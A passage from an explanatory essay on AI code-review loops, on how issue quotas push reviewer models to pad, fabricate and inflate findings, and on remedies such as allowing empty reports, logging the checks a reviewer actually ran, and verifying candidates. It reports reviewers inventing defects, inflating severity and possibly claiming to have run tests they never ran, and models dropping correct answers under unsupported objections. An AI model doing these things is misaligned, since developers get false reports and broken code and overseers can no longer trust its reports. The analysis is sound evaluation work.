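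When a necessary fact is missing, the reviewer can say so instead of choosing the worst case. Feng and colleagues let the models mark a CVSS metric as undetermined. Across the four reports, Haiku used this option 10 times on the original text and 26 times on the reorganised versions, which listed what was unknown. Feng and colleagues recommend sending a person any serious rating that rests on missing information, and having software calculate the final score, since models made arithmetic mistakes as well as errors of judgment.

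### Measuring drift

To measure upward bias, a team can hide the reviewer's labels on a sample of findings and have people check and label each one using the same definitions. The table shows hypothetical results for 100 findings.

| Reviewer's label | No defect | Adjudicated LOW | Adjudicated MEDIUM | Adjudicated HIGH | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH | 10 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| MEDIUM | 8 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 35 |
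| LOW | 2 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The 20 findings with no defect belong in a column of their own, because they are fabricated rather than inflated. Of the 80 real defects, the reviewer labelled 42 correctly, 32 too high and 6 too low. If LOW is 1, MEDIUM is 2 and HIGH is 3, the average bias is

(12 × 1 + 14 × 1 + 6 × 2 − 6 × 1) / 80 = +0.4 levels

The top row would matter more to a team with a merge gate. Only 12 of the 40 HIGH labels are right, and the other 28 (70%) would block a change without good reason. Ten of those 28 are on fabricated findings, and better severity definitions might not remove them.

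A single column can mislead, because mistakes at either end of the scale can go in only one direction. The reviewer underrated 3 of the 15 defects that people labeled HIGH and overrated 20 of the 40 that people labeled LOW. When most defects are minor, even random mistakes raise the average label. Popov and colleagues had a second person label the same sample, which shows how much of the bias an ordinary human rater would also produce.

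Counting the reviewer's HIGH labels without checking whether they are correct is even worse, because models tend to find serious defects more often than minor ones. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a GPT-5.2 agent detected 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium ones. Given 50 of each, it would find about 23 high and 14 medium, so more than 60% of its real findings would be high-severity even if it labelled every one correctly. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), most models' detection rates also fell as severity decreased.

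The adjudicators will disagree as well. Three expert developers labelled 60 of the agent's reviews for *CR-Bench-v2*, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. At least two people should therefore label each finding, and the team should report how often they disagreed before settling on a label. The team should also count overrating and underrating separately, as *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) does when it compares AI reviewers' concerns with those of human reviewers.

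To check whether severity labels rise over repeated reviews, the team can give the reviewer the same set of findings after one, two and four passes and compare the average bias each time. The severity definitions must stay the same throughout. Anthropic lets teams treat any breach of their project instructions as Important instead of a Nit. If a team made this change halfway through, its labels would rise even if the reviewer hadn't changed.

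To test a rule's effect on severity, the experimenter can add severity labels to the earlier comparison of quotas, along with a condition that demands at least one HIGH finding. If the bias for real defects were +0.4 levels without a quota and +0.7 with one, the quota would have added 0.3 levels. The experimenter would also need to compare labels for defects reported in both conditions, because a quota that drew out more minor defects could otherwise seem to change how the reviewer labels defects.

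## What false findings do to the author agent and to people

In an automatic loop, a false finding usually goes to the author agent, the model that wrote the work and now has to revise it.

### One review loop, followed through

The mean function, again only as an illustration, shows how the damage can build up. The author agent accepts all three of the reviewer's findings, about the empty list, the type checks and the variable name, and submits this:

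```python
def mean(values):
    """Return the mean of a non-empty list."""
    if not values:
        return 0.0
    for v in values:
        if not isinstance(v, (int, float)):
            raise TypeError("values must be numbers")
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

One line of working code has become six. The function now raises an error on a list of exact fractions, which the old version averaged correctly. Calls such as "mean(xs=scores)" also fail, because the parameter has a new name. A caller that passes an empty list by mistake now gets a mean of zero instead of an error, so the mistake may go unnoticed.

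The reviewer must then find three issues in the new version. It could report the rejected fractions, the broken callers and the misleading zero, and at least the first two would be real defects. The false findings in the first round led to these defects, but someone who looked only at the precision of the second review would think the reviewer was doing well.

The author agent could instead have rejected the empty-list finding by pointing to the word "non-empty", but its prompt may not allow that. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review: Structured Disagreement for Grounded Agentic Code Review*, tested a protocol that has little in common with BMad's rule beyond the name. In one experiment, they prompted the main agent to rewrite the code "addressing the review" and to output only code, so the agent had nowhere to explain a refusal.

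### When the loop stops

Many review loops are meant to run until the reviewer has nothing left to report. If the reviewer always meets a quota of three findings, that never happens, and the loop stops only when the program runs out of time or money.

A reviewer that sometimes ignores the quota only delays the end. If each review of sound work has an independent probability q of containing a finding, the expected number of reviews before an empty one is

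1 / (1 − q)

When q is 10%, the loop needs about 1.1 reviews on average. When q is 95%, it needs 20, and the author agent may edit the work after 19 of them. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that none of those edits introduces a defect.

Qiu and Gill's protocol ends when a reviewer and a critic agree on their first pass that the work has no flaws. This rule works because the reviewer is free to approve the work. The table compares it with three others when the work is sound but the reviewer must report three findings.

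| The loop stops when | Result on sound work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A review has no findings | It never stops if the reviewer always meets the quota | Only the budget limits the number of edits |
| It reaches a round limit | It stops on schedule, after three filler findings per round | It ignores what the reviews contain |
| No finding has a HIGH label | It stops if the reviewer labels its filler LOW or MEDIUM | One inflated label causes another round |
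| New findings are mostly false or trivial | It stops after one round if the checker recognises the filler | Filler can outnumber a serious defect |

The simplest safeguard is to limit the number of rounds. MARS, a rival method that Qiu and Gill tested, allows at most two. But edits made before the limit can still damage the work. Suppose the loop runs for five rounds, the author agent acts on all 15 filler findings, and each edit has an independent 2% chance of breaking something. The chance that at least one edit does is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. If the loop ends with an edit, nobody reviews the final version.

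A severity threshold works better with a quota than a zero-findings rule does, because the reviewer can meet its minimum with LOW findings and still let the loop end. This depends on accurate labels, though. If the reviewer labels the empty-list crash HIGH on every pass, the loop can run as long as it would under a zero-findings rule.

A rule that stops review when most findings are trivial requires someone to check the findings, and a quota distorts the proportion by adding filler. A review with one serious defect and two filler findings is already mostly trivial, and under a quota of ten the same defect would be one finding in ten. It is safer to count the confirmed findings worth fixing and stop only when a round produces none.

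Some programs decide when to stop by checking the work instead of the findings. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes loops that stop when the text has stopped changing and a quality score has stopped improving, but reports that the full version of this rule was counterproductive in a question-answering test. *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and revises telescope proposals, also compares successive drafts and scores, partly because its reviewer may repeat nearly the same comments. Under a quota, an author agent that obeys every finding keeps changing the text, so such a rule might not stop the loop until the agent starts refusing findings.

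### Repeated reviews of storaged's code

In April 2026, the maintainers of storaged, a group of Linux storage projects, described what happens when people repeat a review without a quota. They used short, general prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 review libblockdev and UDisks, which together contain about 100,000 lines of C. A developer checked whether each issue was real before anyone fixed it, and another reviewed the fix.

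The model seemed to stop after finding a certain number of issues, and running it again after the fixes produced new ones. The maintainers counted 235 issues across all the runs, including 41 cases of poor resource handling, mostly memory leaks. By the last run, the model was finding almost no real issues, and false and trivial findings seemed to outnumber new discoveries. The maintainers gave no count for each run, so it is unclear when another review stopped being worthwhile.

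The reviewer that produced these false findings had no minimum number of issues to report. A quota would have required it to keep reporting issues in the last runs, when it had almost no real ones left to report.

The account also shows that code can still have defects when a prompt produces no new findings. When the maintainers tested the model on two security flaws they already knew about, two general reviews missed both, but a third run that asked for security problems found them. On another occasion, "do a code review" returned mostly praise for UDisks and no critical issues, but asking the model to report any issues or bugs returned 16, three of them high priority. Changing what the reviewer looks for can therefore uncover defects that requiring a set number of findings might not.

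### Correct work that gets worse

An agent given a bug report for an already fixed problem is in much the same position as one given a fabricated finding. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested five models on 200 coding tasks that required no change to the code. They found an "action bias", meaning that agents edited the code anyway. Telling agents to reproduce the problem before editing helped somewhat, but when an earlier fix was incomplete, agents with this instruction wrongly left the code unchanged.

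*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) measured how often unnecessary edits break programs. Models repeatedly tried to fix bugs in solutions to programming-contest problems, though some of the solutions were already correct. Hidden tests checked the result after each round. Overall, a round was at least as likely to break a correct program as to fix an incorrect one.

If a share p of the programs is correct at the start, a round of fixing increases that share only when

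α(1 − p) > βp

If fixing repairs incorrect programs at the same rate as it breaks correct ones, a round increases the number of correct programs on average only when fewer than half are already correct. Suppose both rates are 5% and 90 of 100 programs are correct. One round repairs an average of 0.5 programs and breaks 4.5. If the rates stay the same, about 74 programs are correct after five rounds. A better author therefore has more to lose from indiscriminate fixing. The experiment measured edits to correct code but did not test findings from a reviewer with a quota.

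Qiu and Gill describe a case in which a reviewer's speculation led an agent to write a failing patch. The task was to add one argument to a part of the astronomy library Astropy. Without review, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In the reviewed run, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called another function separately. A critic was supposed to check the review, but it did not reject the question as outside the task. The agent acted on the question and wrote a 32-line patch that failed the tests.

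Review still helped overall. On 500 software tasks, the agent solved 75.2% with the review protocol and 71.6% without it, a net gain of 18 tasks. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the protocol. In another case, the agent's patch after review was about 20 lines long and passed, while its 45-line patch without review failed. The reviewer had no quota, so these results do not show whether review would still help with one.

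*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that, on average, about 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unnecessary. On one benchmark, 11 of 18 models left less unnecessary code than human developers did. A reviewer that keeps asking for more changes could erase that advantage and cause the over-engineering that Anthropic warns about, but the study did not test this.

### Self-review of correct answers

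A model can also spoil correct work when it reviews its own answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve it, and sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Those models are now several generations old.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, repeated this kind of test on newer models. For the hard reasoning questions in the table, each model answered, critiqued its answer, and then revised it. The first three columns of figures are shares of all the multiple-choice questions. The last is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

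| Model | Correct at first | Correct, then wrong | Wrong, then correct | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 27.75% | 9.75% | 8.5% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 13.25% | 12.75% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 39% | 3.25% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42% | 9.75% | 15.5% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84% | 2.93% | 4% | 3% |

Mistral and Haiku lost slightly more correct answers than they gained. The other three models improved, and self-review also helped in most of the other tests. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. But the strongest model rarely changed a correct answer, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to how such models behave now.

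Models did best when they could check an answer mechanically. On logic puzzles where a model can test its solution against every condition, no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from correct to incorrect. In Codenames, a word game with no single correct move, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Asking a model to review work seems riskier when the work has no clear standard, as with prose or software design.

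An objection can change a model's answer without containing any evidence. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered that a program's result would be smaller than 93.5. After a message that included the words "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", the model's reply mentioned a careful recalculation, showed none, and switched to the wrong answer. A neutral request for a final answer did not change its original answer. This single case doesn't show how often models change their answers this way.

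None of these experiments gave author agents correct work with a specific, confident and false review comment. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) used comments of this kind, which blamed a real part of the program for a bug somewhere else. The programs already contained bugs, though, so the comments could misdirect a repair but could not break working code. Giving agents the same kind of comment on correct programs with thorough tests would measure the damage directly.

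### The cost to people

People can stop the damage by rejecting false findings, but they have to read them first. In the earlier example of 100 code changes under a quota of three, 256 of the 300 findings were filler. If each took three minutes to dismiss, the team would spend nearly 13 hours on them. The same reviewer without a quota would produce 10 false findings, which would take half an hour to dismiss.

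For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company about AI review. The table shows how many said they encountered each problem at least half the time.

| Problem with AI comments | Developers |
|---|---|
| They missed important issues | 54% |
| They were too long or complex | 53% |
| The author did not engage with them | 45% |
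| They were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many of them | 39% |
| They were inaccurate | 35% |
| They were difficult or slow to verify | 28% |

These percentages are shares of developers, so they do not mean that 35% of comments were inaccurate. The survey also had no questions about quotas. The most common complaint was that reviewers missed important issues, which quotas are meant to prevent. Still, 78% of developers said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said that it had made their reviews worse.

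Developers interviewed in the same study described how false findings cause harm. One had seen colleagues introduce problems into the code by acting on comments that seemed plausible but made no sense. Another said that the first version of a review bot was so noisy that people were going to ignore it. A third received complaints after letting a reviewing agent post on its own, and now runs it privately and sorts through its comments first.

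Once people start ignoring a reviewer, they also miss its real findings. *Everyone insane or what?* (pm215, 2026), a comment on LWN, cites an article by the makers of Coverity, a tool that searches code for bugs without using a language model. They considered a false-positive rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. They preferred reducing false positives to finding more bugs. They found that users were likely to reject a tool if its first few reports were bad. The quota in the example produces 85% filler, which is far above both figures.

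Linux kernel developers disagree about how much noise is acceptable from Sashiko, an AI tool that reviews proposed kernel changes. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, one developer complained of "useless noise" and had changed their mind about the tool's value. Another trusted its feedback significantly more than human reviews.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. LWN reported that kernel maintainer Andrew Morton saw a high hit rate in a set of Sashiko's reviews. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, replied that a review counted as a hit even if only one of its comments was right. If each review had four comments and only one was correct, 100% of the reviews would be hits, but 75% of the comments would be false. A quota inflates the hit rate per review because each extra comment is another chance for the review to count as a hit.

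No study here varied the number of false findings and measured how many real ones people then missed. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89% of developers who had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed had checked whether the comments were valid, and only 4% mostly ignored them. But developers who check some comments may not check the tenth one in a long list carefully.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

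The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received false findings from outside their project. From April 2019 they paid researchers to report security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that the share of submissions that were real fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% from 2025. He described reports that took a long time to disprove, and said that handling them took a serious mental toll. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

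The incentive was payment for a successful report rather than a quota in a prompt, so a researcher who found nothing could send nothing. But with models, writing a report took almost no effort, and the sender of a false report lost little even if the project rejected it. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that rewards ran from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and that Stenberg blamed this range for reporters labeling everything critical. One report from May 2025 described an attack through a function that did not exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool.

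Money can't be the whole explanation, because Stenberg notes in his post that other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful rise in reports. A few days after the payments stopped, he wrote that ending them might not make much difference. By 22 April, however, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, announced the end of junk reports. The change might have come from the lost reward, better models, or both. The project had also moved its reports to GitHub and then, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains, back to the bounty platform HackerOne, without payment.

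The maintainers' workload did not fall when invented reports became less common. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes a single email from November 2026 that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. It came from an Anthropic scanning service that curl had asked to join. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

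About 91% of the findings pointed to something real, but only 11% were what the service claimed. Most errors were inflated findings, and the maintainers still had to assess each one. Stenberg suggested the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial. The one reversed finding would have been the most dangerous in an automatic loop, where an author agent might have applied the fix without anyone reading it.

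### Whether a false finding can still be useful

Some developers argue that a false finding can show that correct code is hard to understand. In the LWN discussion, pbonzini gave the example of a Sashiko report about a failure that could not happen in the current code, though the report might still justify an explanatory comment. In *Neat*, calvinowens (2026) found it instructive to work out why false findings were wrong, but could see that someone under time pressure might see them only as a burden. pm215 replied to pbonzini that the developer still has to read the report, work out what it claims and prove it wrong.

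False objections can help a developer find unclear code if the reviewer objects to confusing code more often than to clear code. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 correct functions, 20 of which are confusing. Without a quota, it raises false objections to six of the confusing functions and four of the clear ones, so 60% of its objections point to code that could use a comment. If it must report an issue in every function, it objects to all 100, and only 20% of the functions it flags are confusing. That is the same share as in a random sample, so the objections no longer help the developer find unclear code.

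The details of a finding might still help, for instance if a reviewer with a quota for a whole file chose its most confusing function. To test this, developers would have to rate the comments without knowing which prompt produced them. Even then, the benefit depends on a person responding with a sentence of explanation. An author agent that responds by changing the code may break it. In the mean function, the only explanation the empty-list finding could have prompted is the word "non-empty", which the specification already contains.

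## Letting the reviewer report that it found nothing

A designer can replace a quota with an explicit statement that finding no problems is an acceptable answer. Deleting "at least three" from the prompt may not be enough, because a request to find problems still implies that there are some. In Barali and Paudel's extraction experiment, more than a third of the lists were too long even without a minimum.

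### The parts of an allowance

A complete allowance combines a sentence that permits an empty result, an output format that accepts one, a definition of what counts as a finding, and a program that doesn't rerun the review just because the list is empty. For the mean function, the prompt might be:

> Report any input that the specification permits and for which the function returns a wrong result. If you find none, return an empty list.

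This definition excludes all three findings from the earlier example. Without a definition, the reviewer would have to guess whether such remarks were welcome. It would also rarely return nothing, even when allowed to, since almost any code could prompt some suggestion.

If the prompt says the reviewer may report that it found nothing, the output format has to allow that too. When Usman gave models a form with a required field, telling them not to infer an answer made no difference to most of them. A findings list should therefore have no minimum length, and fields such as severity should belong to each finding, so that an empty list leaves no severity to fill in.

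Automatic reruns can undo the other three parts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a team write a script called a Stop hook, which keeps the agent from finishing until a check passes. Anthropic says Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. A Stop hook suits checks with a definite result, such as a test suite. A team that used one to require at least one finding would in effect bring back a quota until Claude Code overrode the script.

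A program needs to rerun a review that failed. Kodus, which makes an AI code reviewer, mentions in *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* that a broken or badly configured model can produce an empty review. The program should therefore record whether the review finished, much as BMad's skill marks skipped reviews.

### Allowances in published prompts

Anthropic warns Claude Code users that a prompt asking for gaps tends to produce a list of them even for sound work, since the reviewer is following its instructions. Acting on every reported gap leads to extra layers of abstraction, defensive code, and tests for cases that can't happen. Anthropic advises users to have the reviewer flag only gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements, and to treat the rest as optional.

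That advice defines a finding without explicitly permitting an empty list, but a reviewer that follows it should more often have nothing to report. Anthropic also tells users to name the plan the reviewer should check the work against. For the mean function, the reviewer would then see the word "non-empty". Anthropic gives no measurements to support its warning, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

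The JSON schema in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* permits an empty result because it requires a list of findings but sets no minimum length. The review prompt does not explicitly permit an empty list. It tells Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag only actionable issues that the change introduced and to avoid nits unless they make the change hard to understand. The schema also requires a verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect", an explanation, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

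The verdict probably makes an empty list easier to return, because a reviewer with no findings still has something to deliver. But the schema also accepts a one-character explanation and a verdict of "patch is incorrect" with no findings. A designer who relies on the verdict should have the program reject such contradictions.

OpenAI's sample scripts handle an empty list of findings differently on GitHub and GitLab. On GitHub, the script skips the line-by-line comments, but a separate step still posts the verdict and explanation. On GitLab, the script exits when it counts zero findings, before posting the summary. A developer who submits a sound change would therefore get a short approval on GitHub but apparently no comment on GitLab, even if Codex returned the same answer.

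A definition can also set a minimum severity. OpenAI says that on GitHub, Codex flags only issues ranked P0 or P1, the two highest of its four priorities. A review without comments means Codex found nothing it ranked that high, but the change could still contain several P2 defects. An author who doesn't know about the threshold may think the review ruled out more than it did.

A reviewer can be told to search widely and still be allowed to find nothing. A skill in OpenAI's Codex repository, listed on skills.sh, requires the main agent to pass on every issue from every sub-agent and sets no maximum or minimum number of findings. If the sub-agents find nothing, the main agent can return an empty list and still follow the instruction.

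PhotoStructure's *Most AI code reviews are noise. Here's how to fix that* (2026), a developer's guide to a custom review skill, tells the reviewer to answer "No issues found" if thorough research finds no real issue. The next instruction is "Do not pad the list." Before reporting anything, the reviewer must follow the code through its callers, look for documents that explain the design, and describe a concrete case in which the code fails.

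The same skill also asks the reviewer to report dead code and comments that only restate a function's name. Neither makes a program fail, so when a correct file has one redundant comment, the reviewer has to choose which instruction to follow. Allowing the reviewer to report that it found nothing works best when the prompt defines a finding the same way throughout.

Letting a reviewer report that it found nothing is an older idea than most coding agents. *DEBATE* (Kim, Kim and Yoon, 2024) describes a system for scoring summaries and chatbot replies. One model gave a score, a critic challenged it, and the first model revised the score. The loop ended when the critic's answer contained "NO ISSUE" or after a fixed number of rounds. Three versions of the critic's prompt included the instruction to "just say NO_ISSUES" if it had no objection.

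A fixed phrase is an unreliable signal. Kim and colleagues printed theirs with a space in one version and an underscore in the other, so if the program and prompts used those exact spellings, the program would not recognise the requested reply. A critic that wrote "I cannot say NO ISSUE" would also end the loop by mistake. Counting the entries in a list avoids both problems.

### What changed when models had permission

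Qodo's *Effective AI code suggestions* describes what happened when the company changed the prompt for its review product, Qodo Merge. Under the old prompt, the model could make up to five suggestions per pull request and was supposed to put bugs and security problems ahead of style. Style suggestions still dominated, and developers began to ignore the feedback. Adding instructions such as "don't suggest documentation improvements" did not help.

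The new prompt limited suggestions to major problems and bugs, and included the instruction "If no relevant suggestions are applicable, return an empty list". Qodo says developers accepted individual suggestions 50% more often, and the share of pull requests in which they applied at least one suggestion rose by 11%.

Qodo made two changes at once, so the improvement may have come from the narrower scope, the permission to report nothing, or both. Qodo credits the narrower scope. The old prompt had a cap rather than a quota, so the comparison also doesn't show the effect of removing a quota. Qodo is a vendor reporting its own figures, and it gives no sample size or starting rates.

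The acceptance rate can also rise while developers accept fewer suggestions. Suppose developers used to accept 80 of the 400 suggestions made on 100 pull requests, or 20%. If the new prompt produced 150 suggestions on the same number of pull requests and developers accepted 45, the rate would be 30%, a relative increase of 50%.

The second figure is somewhat reassuring, because suppressing many useful suggestions would probably have reduced the share of pull requests with at least one applied. But a correct empty list doesn't raise that share, so a sound pull request with no suggestions counts the same as a faulty one whose bug the model missed. To see whether the allowance itself works, Qodo would need to test the broad and narrow scopes, each with and without the sentence allowing an empty list, and include sound pull requests as controls.

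A medical experiment isolated the effect of permission more cleanly, though it did not test reviewers. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models requests about 50 drugs that wrongly treated the brand-name and generic versions of a drug as different medicines. For example, a model might be asked to write a letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match the two names almost perfectly.

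The researchers then added a sentence telling the model it could reject the request. In another version, they also told it to recall how the two names were related before answering. For three of the models, the table shows how many of the 50 requests each one rejected.

| Model | Original request | With permission to reject | With permission and a reminder to recall the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 31 | 47 |
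| GPT-4 | 0 | 32 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | About the same | 46 |

Permission alone had a large effect on the two GPT models and little effect on Llama. Even for the GPT models, more than a third of the false requests still succeeded. Adding the reminder helped all three, which suggests that a reviewer might also benefit from being told to reread the specification before writing findings. However, with both additions, the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, rejected 33 requests without correctly explaining what was wrong with them, up from one.

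The experiment is an analogy for issue quotas. A request to find three issues in sound work also contains a false premise, but a reviewer has to examine the work to discover this, while these models already knew the drug names. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may reject more of these requests without being told they can.

### Whether an allowance hides real defects

The main objection to letting a reviewer report that it found nothing is that this could bring back the problem that led designers to use quotas. An empty list takes almost no work to write, and models have been lenient in other tests. A reviewer could skim a file, return nothing and still be following its instructions. Wording meant to discourage weak findings could also discourage real ones.

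Chen and colleagues trained two of the smaller models on 300 examples of rejecting illogical requests. On a new set of cancer drugs, the trained GPT-4o mini rejected all 100 false requests, compared with 12 before training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 valid requests, and the trained Llama 3 8B complied with only 12. The researchers considered this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals. For a reviewer, the equivalent of refusing a valid request would be returning an empty list for faulty work. Chen and colleagues did not run this check on the models that were only told in the prompt that they could refuse, so how often those models would refuse valid requests is unknown.

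*DEBATE* also gives the objection some support. The neutrally prompted critic could accept a score, while the strictest critic had to criticise it "as much as possible". With GPT-4, the system's rankings of a set of news summaries had a correlation with human rankings of 0.507 under the neutral critic and 0.597 under the strictest, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

However, the prompts differed in tone as well as in whether they let the critic report no issues. Kim and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that told the critic to question every assumption but let it report no issues when it was "absolutely sure" the score was right. The correlation was 0.601, essentially the same as under the strict prompt. Demanding scrutiny and letting the critic report no issues can therefore work together, at least when the critic is judging scores. None of these figures measures how many false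 objections the critics raised.

When OpenAI trained a reviewer for Codex, it accepted losing some real findings in return for comments that developers would trust. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe this choice as "modestly reduced recall" in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They could adjust the tradeoff by instructing the reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, or as many findings as possible. The wording of a prompt can therefore suppress real findings, though they were varying how cautious the reviewer was, not testing the effect of permission to find nothing.

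The researchers express the value of reporting a possible bug as

p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the finding is correct, S is the cost saved by catching the bug, V is the cost of having a person check the finding, and F is the damage from a false alarm. The finding is worth reporting when this is above zero, which means when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose V is 5 and F is 20. If catching the bug would save 100, the reviewer should report it when p is above 25/120, or 21%. If catching it would save 1,000, as with a leak of customer data, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. For a small bug worth 20, it rises to 62.5%. A prompt that asks only for findings the reviewer is certain of could be dangerous for severe bugs, even if it is sensible for small ones. A designer could ask for stronger evidence for less harmful bugs, provided the reviewer doesn't exaggerate the harm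 to get a weak finding past the threshold.

Under the formula, a report with no findings means only that no suspicion was strong enough to justify a person's time. The reviewer may have had suspicions below that threshold, and the code may still have defects.

How much an author should trust an empty list depends on how common defects are and how often the reviewer misses them. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers, assuming that 30 of 100 changes contain a serious defect.

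| Reviewer | Defective changes it flags | Sound changes it flags | Empty reports | Empty reports on defective changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 18 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 68 | 12 (18%) |
| More cautious about reporting | 12 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 81 | 18 (22%) |
| Approves everything unread | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100 | 30 (30%) |

The cautious reviewer halves false alarms but misses six more defective changes. Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs in the formula. An empty report from even the thorough reviewer only reduces the chance of a serious defect from 30% to 18%, so a team that treats empty reports as proof of safety will be wrong almost one time in five.

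Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on clean reviews a serious risk. Codex commented on 36% of the pull requests it had written entirely by itself, and authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments. The researchers don't say how many of the other 64% contained defects that Codex missed. They report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, which is encouraging, but they give no figures.

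Better tools can reduce false alarms without making the reviewer more cautious. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole code repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when they gave it only the change. Prompt wording may matter less. Kodus found that most of its prompt changes had little effect on recall, though this is another vendor's result and does not isolate the effect of letting the reviewer report nothing.

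### A zero-finding report that shows its work

A designer can let the reviewer return no findings but still require it to state what it examined, which checks it ran and what it could not check. Like a quota, this requirement is meant to make the reviewer careful, but the reviewer can meet it truthfully even when the work is sound.

For the mean function, a report might contain the following. The example is an illustration, like the function itself.

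| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Result | No defects found |
| Examined | The whole function and its one-line specification |
| Ran | mean([4]) returned 4.0; mean([1, 2, 6]) returned 3.0; mean([-2, 2]) returned 0.0 |
| Checked by reading | The function divides the sum by the number of items; the specification excludes empty lists |
| Could not check | Whether callers ever pass an empty list; whether they use numbers so large that the sum exceeds Python's floating-point range |

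A person can dispute each part of this report, whereas "looks good" contains nothing specific to dispute. Someone who knows the calling code can answer the question about empty lists, and someone who thinks three inputs are too few can try more.

The last row also keeps weak suspicions on record. In Python, adding two copies of 1e308 (a 1 followed by 308 zeros) gives infinity, so the function returns infinity instead of the true mean. The specification sets no range, and most programs will never handle such large numbers. Under a quota, a reviewer could easily report this as HIGH. Recording it as an unchecked condition informs the rare team that does handle such numbers, without instructing an author agent to change the code.

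The "could not check" field should also accept an empty answer. Requiring every report to name a limitation sets a quota of one caveat, and the reviewer may pad that field instead. The report on a large change should also be short enough to read, perhaps with the list of files in a separate log.

Some security products already report their coverage. OpenAI tells users of Codex Security that, before they look at a scan's findings, they should check which parts of the code it reviewed and which it explicitly deferred. If a scan deferred the login code, a report of no vulnerabilities is not evidence that this code is safe.

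In such a report, the reviewer can invent checks as easily as it can invent a defect. A language model can predict that mean([4]) should return 4.0 and falsely claim that it ran the function. For a function this simple, the prediction would be correct, so nobody could tell from the text that the model hadn't run it. Requiring a minimum number of checks would make this worse, because the reviewer would again have a quota to meet.

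The program that runs the reviewer should therefore supply the evidence. When the reviewer opens a file or runs a command, the program can save the file's name and version, the exact command, and the output. It can then fill in the "examined" and "ran" rows from those records, so the model writes only the conclusions. If the reviewer reports a test that does not appear in the records, the program can reject the claim without using another model to check it.

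AWS provides logs of this kind for its Security Agent, showing what the agent examined and how it reached its conclusions. Anthropic has a built-in reviewer that compares Claude's claims with the record of what ran and looks for problems such as results Claude reported as computed when nothing had run. When it flags a problem, Claude has to correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply. The reviewer is also a model and can make mistakes, but it doesn't have to rely on Claude's account alone.

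Records prove that a check took place but don't show how good it was. A faulty averaging function that always divided by three would still return the correct mean, 3.0, for the list [1, 2, 6], so a reviewer that tried only lists of three numbers could produce a genuine log and miss the bug. Trying a list of one number would expose it. A log can also show that the reviewer opened a file, but not that it understood the contents. Anthropic says its reviewer doesn't rerun analyses or judge whether Claude chose the right method for the research question.

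A team can test whether the reviewer's empty reports deserve trust by occasionally giving it work with a planted defect. For the mean function, the team could change the divisor to three and leave the specification as it is. If the reviewer still returns "No defects found", it has failed, and the team could not have learned this from the report alone, however detailed its list of checks.

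## Collecting many candidates and checking each one

A designer can also separate the search for problems from the decision to report them. The first stage lists every suspicion as a candidate, and a verification step then drops the candidates that fail a check. Anthropic's Code Review and BMad's triage both work this way. The search can be speculative because nobody acts on a candidate until it has passed the check.

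No published experiment seems to have tested such a filter on the output of a reviewer with a quota, so any estimate of its effect on filler has to rely on arithmetic and on tests of filters on ordinary reviews.

### What a filter does to a padded list

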